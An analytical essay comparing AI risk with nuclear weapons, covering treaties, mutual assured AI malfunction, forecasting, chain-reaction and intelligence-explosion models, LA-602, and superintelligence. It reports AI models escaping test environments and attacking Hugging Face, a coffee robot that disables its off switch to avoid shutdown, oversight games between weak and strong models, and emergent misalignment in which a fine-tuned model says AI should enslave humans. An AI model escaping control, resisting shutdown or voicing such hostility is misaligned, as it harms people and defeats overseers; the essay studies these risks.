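The bombings of August 1945 showed what an atomic bomb would do to a city. AI has had no comparable demonstration, and a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, published in Russian by Minval, describes this as a major obstacle to controlling AI. The essay discusses recent cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These cases alarmed Washington, but according to the essay they are unlikely to create lasting political pressure, because they were remote from most people's lives and had done no large-scale damage.

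The argument is about politics. The absence of an AI Hiroshima is little evidence about the danger itself, since nuclear weapons had killed nobody before August 1945 either. Even the political argument needs qualifying, because the Baruch Plan failed within eighteen months of Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. A disaster might shock governments into talking about AI without giving them any shared interest in a deal.

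The last property in the table may be the most important. A warhead stays in its bunker until a person moves it, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found their own way out of a test. Gibbons concludes that nuclear weapons look much easier to secure than advanced AI. This difference weakens any plan that relies on guarding the technology from outsiders, since the AI may also be trying to get out. It also suggests that Musk's comparison could understate the danger, although critics of the comparison usually present the differences as reasons for scepticism. It doesn't show that the comparison does understate the danger, because an agent's abilities and access limit the harm it can cause.

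### Luck, nuclear winter and the value of an imperfect comparison

The *Foreign Affairs* essay disputes that nuclear controls worked, which people who want to copy them usually assume. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early weapons programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. Determined states such as India and Pakistan built the bomb anyway. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian account of the same essay, stresses the role of luck in avoiding nuclear war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. American fighters armed with nuclear weapons also took off to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace.

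If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of getting through all 81 years without one would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. At 3% a year, it would still be about 8%. The absence of nuclear war could therefore be due to excellent controls or to a good deal of luck, so people who propose an AI treaty can't cite it as proof that the nuclear treaties worked. However, an incomplete arrangement can still be much better than nothing.

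*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objects to comparing AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack and suggests nuclear winter as a closer match. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and people starve even in countries that were not bombed. According to the article, AI's harms can be expected to build up through similarly complicated chains of disruption, and disinformation and political polarisation are examples already under way.

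The proposal improves the comparison for gradual harms and is a useful warning that there may be no single moment when everyone recognises the danger. But it doesn't make the stakes smaller, since some models of nuclear winter predict billions of deaths, far more than the explosions would cause. The harms in the examples are also much less severe than mass starvation. They show that AI can harm societies indirectly, but the climate effects of smoke are not evidence that such harms could grow into a catastrophe.

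Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can help without a close match, and "permissive action links" support this view well. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Americans shared the technology with the Soviet Union because both sides were safer if both had it. Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear model overall, but they also want rivals to share safety technology for AI. Ding (2024) studied when such sharing succeeded and found that sharing more complex technology required more trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

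Horowitz and Kahn's preferred models may not fit AI either. They favor bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Airlines and governments want aircraft to land safely in one another's countries, so they have a strong reason to follow common rules. An AI company that expects to win a race by skipping a test has the opposite incentive, and a government may want it to win.

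### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took a concept from nuclear strategy and rebuilt it for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The original concept, mutual assured destruction, describes two nuclear powers that can each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. Neither gains by striking first. Under MAIM, states would be deterred from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence by the knowledge that rivals could wreck the attempt. The argument has four steps:

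1. A state that built superintelligence could overpower its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would see the attempt as a threat to their survival.
2. They would find out about it in time, through spies, hacking and satellite images.
3. They could disable the project, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres.
4. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt.

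The claim about survival assumes that AI has something like a finish line. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating the competition as a race with a single finish line and a single victor. Horowitz and Kahn add that even one old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception. If progress is gradual, rivals may never see a moment that clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do suggest a warning sign, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research with so little human help that progress accelerates sharply.

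Rivals would then have to recognise that sign from outside. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that spies flag 90% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the others. On average they would raise 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones. About two out of three alarms would be false, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

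Disabling a project also becomes harder over time. A developer can spread its work across many sites, bury them, or keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere. Destroying a data centre would deprive the owner of months or years of computing power, but any copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive.

The most serious difficulty with MAIM is timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state can wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate. MAIM relies on the threat of prevention, so a state that waits too long loses its chance to act. That creates pressure to strike early, which nuclear strategists worked to avoid. Kluth argues that rational opponents who meet repeatedly can reach a stable truce, as the superpowers did, but that AI is changing too fast for this to happen in the wider AI rivalry.

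Israel's air strikes on the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes are closer precedents for MAIM than the Cold War stand-off, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do. In 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. They decided against it, and China tested one that October. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy describes the conventional view that nuclear weapons turn contests between states into tests of nerve, won by the side more willing to run risks. China might doubt that an American president would bomb its data centres, and keep building them.

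Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of these problems. They recommend that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They also want data centres to be far from cities and rivals to be able to inspect one another's projects. Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that, whatever anyone recommended, a powerful state would be tempted to sabotage a project that threatened its survival, and that the useful question is therefore how to make the resulting stand-off more stable.

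That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a description of what governments may want to do, but it is less convincing as a promise of stability. The proposal depends on inspections that may not be feasible, and a state that opens its data centres to inspectors also helps its rivals choose targets. Comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction helps show what deterrence would require. It also shows that states lack the ability to wait with AI, which is what made nuclear deterrence stable.

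### How a comparison changes a forecast

A forecaster often begins with a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a starting probability, and then adjusts for what is special about the new case. Anyone who compares AI with nuclear weapons has already chosen a class. Take the question of how likely a given country is to have strong AI of its own about 75 years after the first country builds it. The record so far gives very different starting points:

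| Reference class | Countries that have the technology | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 9 of 193 | 5% |
| Nuclear power | About 30 of 193 | 16% |
| General-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers | Practically all | Nearly 100% |

A forecaster who finds all three classes relevant can combine them. Weights of 50%, 20% and 30% give a starting probability of 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 16% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 36%. The differences between AI and nuclear technology should affect these weights. Because models are easy to copy, general-purpose technologies deserve more weight for this question than they would if AI depended on a material like plutonium. The weights are a matter of judgement, and other classes are possible. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of other non-kinetic innovations in international security,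 meaning those that do not work by physical force.

The probability of human extinction is much harder to estimate, because no class contains a single example. Laplace's rule, a common way to handle a count of zero, estimates the probability as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases and s is the number in which the event happened. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants onwards. None has caused extinction, so the rule gives 1/26, or about 4%. If the class is nuclear weapons alone, there is one case and the rule gives 1/3, or 33%. It also gives 33% for nuclear power, although hardly anyone thinks a reactor is as likely to end humanity as a nuclear arsenal. The estimate depends on how many cases the forecaster counted, so it is almost no guide to how dangerous a technology is.

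The choice still matters after new evidence arrives. Suppose two forecasters start at 4% and 33%, and both then learn something that is five times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. The first forecaster's odds of 1 to 25 become 5 to 25, which is 17%. The second's odds of 1 to 2 become 5 to 2, which is 71%. Both updated correctly on the same evidence, but one now thinks extinction unlikely and the other thinks it probable.

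Fear or hope could easily affect a forecast by changing which technology the forecaster compares AI with. Someone who dreads AI may think of bombs, while someone excited by it may think of electricity, and either choice will seem natural to the person making it. Forecasters can guard against this by choosing their reference classes and weights before they calculate the forecast, and by publishing the result for each class separately.

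## Chain reactions and the ignition of the atmosphere as models for AI risk

A forecaster can use a reference class without knowing how a disaster would happen. Physicists in the 1940s instead calculated from the physics whether a pile of uranium would run out of control and whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. People who write about AI use the first episode to explain how machine intelligence might suddenly take off, and the second as a standard of care for AI companies.

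### Chicago Pile-1

The number of fissions in a chain reaction after n generations is

N = N₀ × kⁿ

where N₀ is the number at the start and k is the multiplication factor. If k is 1.0006, a thousand fissions cause 1,000.6 in the next generation, and the number doubles after about 1,155 generations. If k is 0.9994, it halves in about the same number.

The time 1,155 generations take depends on when the neutrons are released. Most leave the nucleus at once and, in a pile of uranium and graphite, cause the next fission about a thousandth of a second later. If all of them did, the power would double in little more than a second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed. They come from fragments of the split nuclei about 13 seconds later on average. This raises the average length of a generation to roughly 0.0065 × 13 + 0.001, or 0.086 seconds, so the power takes about a minute and a half to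 double.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first such pile, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives a k of about 1.0006 with all the control strips removed, and a doubling time of about a minute, which is fairly close to the rough estimate above. With one of the strips a centimetre from the critical position, the power took hours to rise appreciably. An operator could keep the power steady by occasionally moving a strip a centimetre or two.

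Delayed neutrons give this protection only while k is very close to 1. At 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994, so the reaction can't grow until the delayed neutrons arrive. At 1.01, the prompt neutrons alone have a factor of 1.0034, and the power doubles about every fifth of a second. An increase of less than 1% in k therefore turns a reaction that people can control by hand into one that they can't.

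The physicists knew in advance roughly where the threshold was. They had tested smaller piles of the same materials and calculated what k would be if each pile were infinitely large. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives 1.07 for uranium metal in graphite and 1.03 to 1.04 for uranium oxide. A real pile leaks neutrons through its surface, so it has to reach a certain size before k gets to 1.

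They also took measurements as they built. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this radioactivity, which gave a number that would fall to zero when k reached 1. The number was 149 at the 36th layer, 25 at the 51st and 9.5 at the 54th. A straight line through the last two readings reaches zero just before the 56th layer. The team stopped at the 57th, and on 2 December 1942 the pile sustained a chain reaction.

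Tests on smaller piles had slightly overestimated how large the pile needed to be to become critical. It did so at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for. This error could have been dangerous, but it did no harm because the builders checked the pile every day and kept cadmium strips in it, any one of which could stop the reaction. Arthur Compton, who ran the project in Chicago, had allowed the experiment in a crowded city without asking the university's president. He trusted Fermi's calculations and thought the delayed neutrons would give the operators enough time to react.

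### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person could set off a chain reaction by designing even better machines. There would then, he wrote, "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used Fermi's pile to illustrate this idea in a 2008 essay on AI and global risk. The process dies out if each improvement that an AI system makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, but continues if the average is 1.0006. People might therefore see years of modest progress and then a sudden change, without a great breakthrough in between. Yudkowsky also warned against judging the speed of the reaction by the speed of the research, since physicists had needed years to build a pile whose power doubled in a minute.

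A growth model that economists use for research makes the threshold precise. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that better software means more research. Research output rises as A to the power λ, while further improvements get harder to find as A to the power β. The growth rate of the software is then

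growth rate = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Here is one case on each side of the threshold, with a first doubling that takes a year:

| | λ = 1, β = 0.7 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
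| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement | 4.7 years | 30 years |

In the faster case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about five years and four months. No real system can do that, so λ would have to fall or β rise at some point, but the improvement could be enormous before then. In the slower case, progress slows down even though AI systems do all the research there too, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

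Yudkowsky's comparison illustrates the existence of a threshold better than it describes growth above it. A nuclear reaction with k constant at 1.0006 doubles at regular intervals, which corresponds to λ = β in the growth model, whereas an explosion in Good's sense requires intervals that keep shrinking. A process below the threshold can also be fast. If the first doubling in the slower case took a month instead of a year, the thousandfold improvement would take about two and a half years, even though each doubling would take longer than the one before.

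### Estimates of the AI threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate which side of the threshold AI research is on. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the supply of researchers and computing power stopped growing. In their model three quantities multiplied together have to exceed 1:

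- the growth in software efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have been roughly tripling every year
- the extra research effort that comes from a more capable AI model, which nobody has measured properly
- the gain in capability from more efficient software, which they put at 6.5.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. At a value of 6.5, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. The gain in research productivity from each point, which has not been measured, therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

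The gain appears to be less than that, based on the best available figures. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of four is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they think the feedback is getting stronger and might reach the threshold soon.

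The conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. The threshold depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing, and published estimates for the whole process of making a model range from about 3.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average.

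Other corrections make an acceleration less likely. The engineers estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If the extra effort brought only the usual rate of progress, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

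Faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments still need computing time. Suppose engineering takes half of a project's time and becomes four times as fast, while experiments take as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5%, of its former time, so research is only 1.6 times as fast. This may help explain why Anthropic reported a large gain in productivity but, in one of its system cards, found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress. METR's estimate that the company's pace had roughly doubled doesn't clearly contradict this finding, because the estimate is imprecise and covers only well-defined tasks. Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that the threshold had been crossed, because Anthropic could have doubled its pace by hiring people and buying chips.

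Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. If a model's training cost consisted of two equal parts and AI could improve only one of them, even reducing that part to nothing would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to do best where a computer can check the result quickly, such as in making code run faster. They think it may be less useful for designing new kinds of model, so there could be a burst of progress on software and mathematics while harder-to-check abilities improve slowly. But higher revenue lets companies buy more chips and data, which could keep progress accelerating even if the software feedback were too weak to do so alone.

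### Why physicists could measure k in advance

Fermi's team could learn about a large pile from a small one because neutrons behave the same way in both. They knew how a pile's shape and size affected neutron leakage, and they could make the pile safe again by pushing in a strip of cadmium. Researchers trying to measure the AI ratio have none of these advantages. The ratio probably changes with each new model, so a measurement on last year's systems may not apply to next year's. The historical record is hard to interpret because staff, chips and software all grew together. Companies also keep the necessary data private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research spending that goes on running AI models to do research.

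Some of these obstacles are practical and could be overcome. A company could give randomly chosen teams a better model and measure how much more research they finished. If it repeated the experiment with each new model, it could plot the ratio over time and estimate when it would reach 1, much as Fermi's team did with its foil readings. However, Fermi's team could add one thin layer at a time and had good theoretical reasons to expect a nearly straight line. AI researchers don't know what the curve should look like or how far one new model will move them along it.

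*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the reactor comparison further. Its model includes a gain, a delay before better AI makes research more productive, and a "frontier hardness", which is how much harder further improvements get as capability rises. The delay acts like delayed neutrons in a reactor, since an AI company needs time to train, test and deploy a new model. A longer delay would give people more time to notice an acceleration. But companies have a strong incentive to shorten the delay, and AI systems may help them do it, whereas reactor operators can't make fission fragments decay faster, so it would be unwise to count on the delay as a safety margin.

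### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, that a fission bomb might set the air or the sea on fire, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The bomb's heat might make light nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and ignite the next layer, and the fire might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, dismissed the idea immediately. Compton was more alarmed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as calling it "the ultimate catastrophe" and saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk it.

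At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted by the physics forum contributor undefined314, that this work had settled the question. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in report LA-602. Hackaday places the report six months before the first test of July 1945, but it dates from 1946, so we can't learn from it exactly what the physicists had calculated before the test.

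The report compares the rate at which hot air would gain energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with the rate at which it would lose energy through radiation from fast electrons. This radiation escapes easily because the surrounding air is transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, two nuclei reacted whenever they collided, and all the energy released stayed in the hot air.

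Even then the losses exceeded the gains. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, fell as the air got hotter and reached its lowest value, about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. A bomb would have to heat more than a thousand cubic metres, and over such a volume electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with light (Compton scattering). Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still wanted further research, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

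LA-602 gives no probability of disaster, and its safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into one without some idea of how wrong the inputs might be. The figure of "three in a million" comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Her article is usually quoted as saying that three in a million was the highest risk he would accept, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a *Guardian* report, says he put the odds at slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of the other figure. Because it isn't clear what calculation could have produced either number, and Bethe thought ignition was impossible, the figure is poor evidence of what the physicists believed in 1945.

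### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a genuine calculation would have left something out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

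P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose, for illustration, that a sound calculation gives a one-in-a-billion chance of igniting the atmosphere. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in it, and that ignition would have a one-in-10,000 chance if there were a flaw. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000001

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the calculated risk a hundredfold would barely change the total.

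Particle physicists faced the same problem with the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The theory behind such a number must be far more likely than that to be wrong, so the number adds very little to the claim that the risk is small if the theory is right. A second argument that doesn't depend on the same theory helps much more, such as the fact that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

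The formula is easy to misuse, because nobody can look up P(X|not A). A mistake in a safety calculation doesn't make the disaster likely. For example, a bridge will probably stand even if the engineer made an error in showing that it would. Someone could make almost any experiment look intolerably risky by assigning a high value to P(X|not A) without a reason.

Still, experts do make serious errors about nuclear explosions. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 released far more energy than its designers had calculated. Clark's *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref* (2001), a mailing-list post that draws on the memoir of a man who attended most of the American tests, says they expected about 5 megatons at best and got over 15. Other accounts put the prediction nearer 6. The designers had assumed that only one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute much to the explosion.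 But the fuel contained even more lithium-7, and fast neutrons split that too, producing extra tritium for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

An error of that size in the nitrogen reaction rate would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had already assumed a rate near the highest that seemed physically possible, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo had left out a reaction altogether. LA-602 also gives a second reason to expect no ignition, which is that a bomb would have to heat an enormous amount of air. Castle Bravo is therefore a good reason to doubt a single best estimate, but a weaker reason to doubt a calculation that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

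### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety, called on AI companies to follow Compton's reported example. In a paper with three of his students, he proposed that they calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him arguing that it wasn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create political pressure for common safety rules. He himself calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

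In their paper, Tegmark and his students had AI models play games in which a weaker model tried to supervise a stronger one, and they used the results to estimate how oversight would fare as the gap in ability widened. The results are useful evidence about supervision, but a forecast for superintelligence requires extending them to systems far more capable than any that played the games. It also requires assumptions about what a superintelligence would want and what else people would do to contain it. LA-602 went beyond the available measurements too, but it used well-tested physics to put an upper limit on the reaction rate. There is no comparable limit on how capable an AI system can be at escaping control.

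Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) objects that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. People in the industry call their best guesses "p(doom)", but some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two companies could publish very different figures because they define the disaster differently.

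*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers this kind of objection with the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it in cold weather. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. When people must make a decision, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert estimates. This is a good reason not to ignore AI risk just because nobody can calculate it. It gives less support to Tegmark's proposal, because the *Challenger* engineers had damaged seals from earlier flights and a specific account of how the cold could make a seal fail. AI companies have seen models escape from tests, but researchers don't agree on how to use those incidents to estimate the probability of permanently losing control.

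A company could still learn something by attempting the calculation, since it would have to publish its assumptions and let outsiders challenge them. Like any other safety calculation, the result would need correcting for the chance that the model behind it is wrong. Suppose a company calculates a 1% chance of losing control and is 50% sure that its model of the danger is sound. The sound-model case contributes 50% of 1%, or 0.5%, to the full probability. The other case contributes 50% of the chance of disaster if the model is wrong, which could be anything from 0% to 100% without an agreed theory. The full probability could therefore lie anywhere between 0.5% and 50.5%, even though the company's published figure would be 1%.

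## The worst case: a malevolent superintelligence

A company that calculates its chance of losing control of an AI system has to make an assumption about why the system would resist. Most researchers who worry about superintelligence fear that it would harm people in pursuit of some other aim, not out of malice. In films the reason is usually malice. Skynet in *The Terminator* sends robots to hunt people down, and the machines in *The Matrix* enslave them. A critic who shows that these plots are implausible has not refuted the researchers' argument.

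### Malevolence, misuse and indifference

People use "malevolent AI" for three scenarios with different causes:

- an AI system wants to harm people, so that their suffering or death is one of its goals
- malicious people build or retrain a system to do harm
- a system doesn't care about people either way, and its goals conflict with theirs.

In 2016, Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy complained that almost nobody had published work on how to make intentionally harmful AI, although computer-security researchers routinely publish attacks so that others can defend against them. They thought armies, governments, companies, criminals and doomsday cults might all want such a system. Two of their main warning signs were a lack of outside oversight and secret source code. Secrecy is a less useful sign now, because most leading AI companies keep their best models secret, and publishing a model's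 weights would let malicious people retrain it. The risk of deliberate misuse doesn't depend on any theory of what goals an AI would develop, since people supply the goals.

Eden concluded in 2016 that almost all careful writers had dismissed aggressive malevolence as fantasy. He compared the danger of indifference to what people do to animals. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it, and road builders destroy anthills without hating ants. His example for AI is Bostrom's paperclip factory, in which a superintelligence programmed to make paperclips devotes the whole Earth to making them. Eden also included machines that mean well but misunderstand what people value, such as one that decides everyone would be better off on hallucinogenic drugs.

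Eden dismissed malevolence because he saw no reason for a human trait like hatred to appear in a machine by itself. He thought people expect it because they imagine that any mind must resemble their own. That view was reasonable in 2016, but companies have since trained their models on vast amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of hatred that the models can imitate.

### How indifference could lead to conflict

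The argument that an indifferent machine could be deadly starts from what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't change its goal to winning. The thesis is only about what is possible, as Carlsmith points out, so the goals that training produces might still be mostly harmless.

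Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence's goals will not be the ones its developers intended. Developers do not write the goals of a modern AI system but adjust its weights until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who love sweet food and use contraception. The comparison is informative but imperfect, because AI developers can test a system and retrain it when they dislike the result.

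The next step is that some things are useful for nearly any goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot gets one point for delivering a cup and nothing for anything else:

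Leave the off switch alone, with a 10% chance that someone uses it: expected score 0.90
Disable the switch first, with a 1% chance of failing for other reasons: expected score 0.99

A robot that maximises its expected score for delivering coffee disables its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't deliver the coffee once someone has turned it off.

A machine would come into conflict with people if they obstructed its goals. People can switch it off or change those goals, and they use energy, land and computers that it could use. Carlsmith notes that the machine wouldn't have to hate people to harm them, since harming those who threaten its objectives could be useful.

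The argument is weakest for machines with limited tasks. A system whose only goal is to translate a document by noon gains little from controlling a power station. Eden points out that Omohundro assumed self-improving systems that maximise a definite measure of success, under particular conditions such as free-market competition. Carlsmith tries not to rely on that kind of maximising, and limits his argument to systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Such a system would still have to defeat people's attempts to stop it.

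### LeCun and Etzioni's objections

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People have that desire because their ancestors were social animals that competed with one another. AI systems have no such ancestry, so Zador and LeCun expected them to want power only if somebody built the desire in.

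This is a good argument against spontaneous malevolence, but it doesn't answer the case of the coffee robot, which has no desire to dominate anybody. Russell raised that case in an online debate with LeCun the same year. LeCun replied that it would be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that designers could add them to its objective. In the example above, a penalty of more than 0.09 points would be enough to stop the robot from disabling the switch. But the robot might then hide from its owner, or talk the owner out of using the switch, unless the designers had penalised those actions too. LeCun and Russell therefore disagree mainly about engineering. LeCun expects designers to find and correct such omissions as they go along, while Russell worries that they will miss one in a machine powerful enough to stop them from correcting it.

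Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected in 2016 that the experts were not worried. He surveyed fellows of the main American AI society for an article that *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

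Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Three quarters of his respondents expected it eventually, and someone who expects a danger in forty years may still want to prepare for it now. Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence being close. Dafoe and Russell were right. The survey is a useful record of what specialists expected in 2016, but it provides hardly any evidence about the danger.

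### Emergent misalignment

Both Eden and LeCun assumed that hostility would not appear in a machine unless somebody put it there. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, produced hostile answers by accident. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o a little further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and recommendations of illegal acts.

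On a selected set of such questions, 20% of the new model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The share rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. They chose the questions, so the percentages don't measure how often such a model would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

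Comparison models helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention matters, because a programmer who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is behaving maliciously, and the model may have learned to behave like that sort of character in general. A model that they trained to comply with harmful requests helped people who wanted to do harm but didn't show the same broad hostility.

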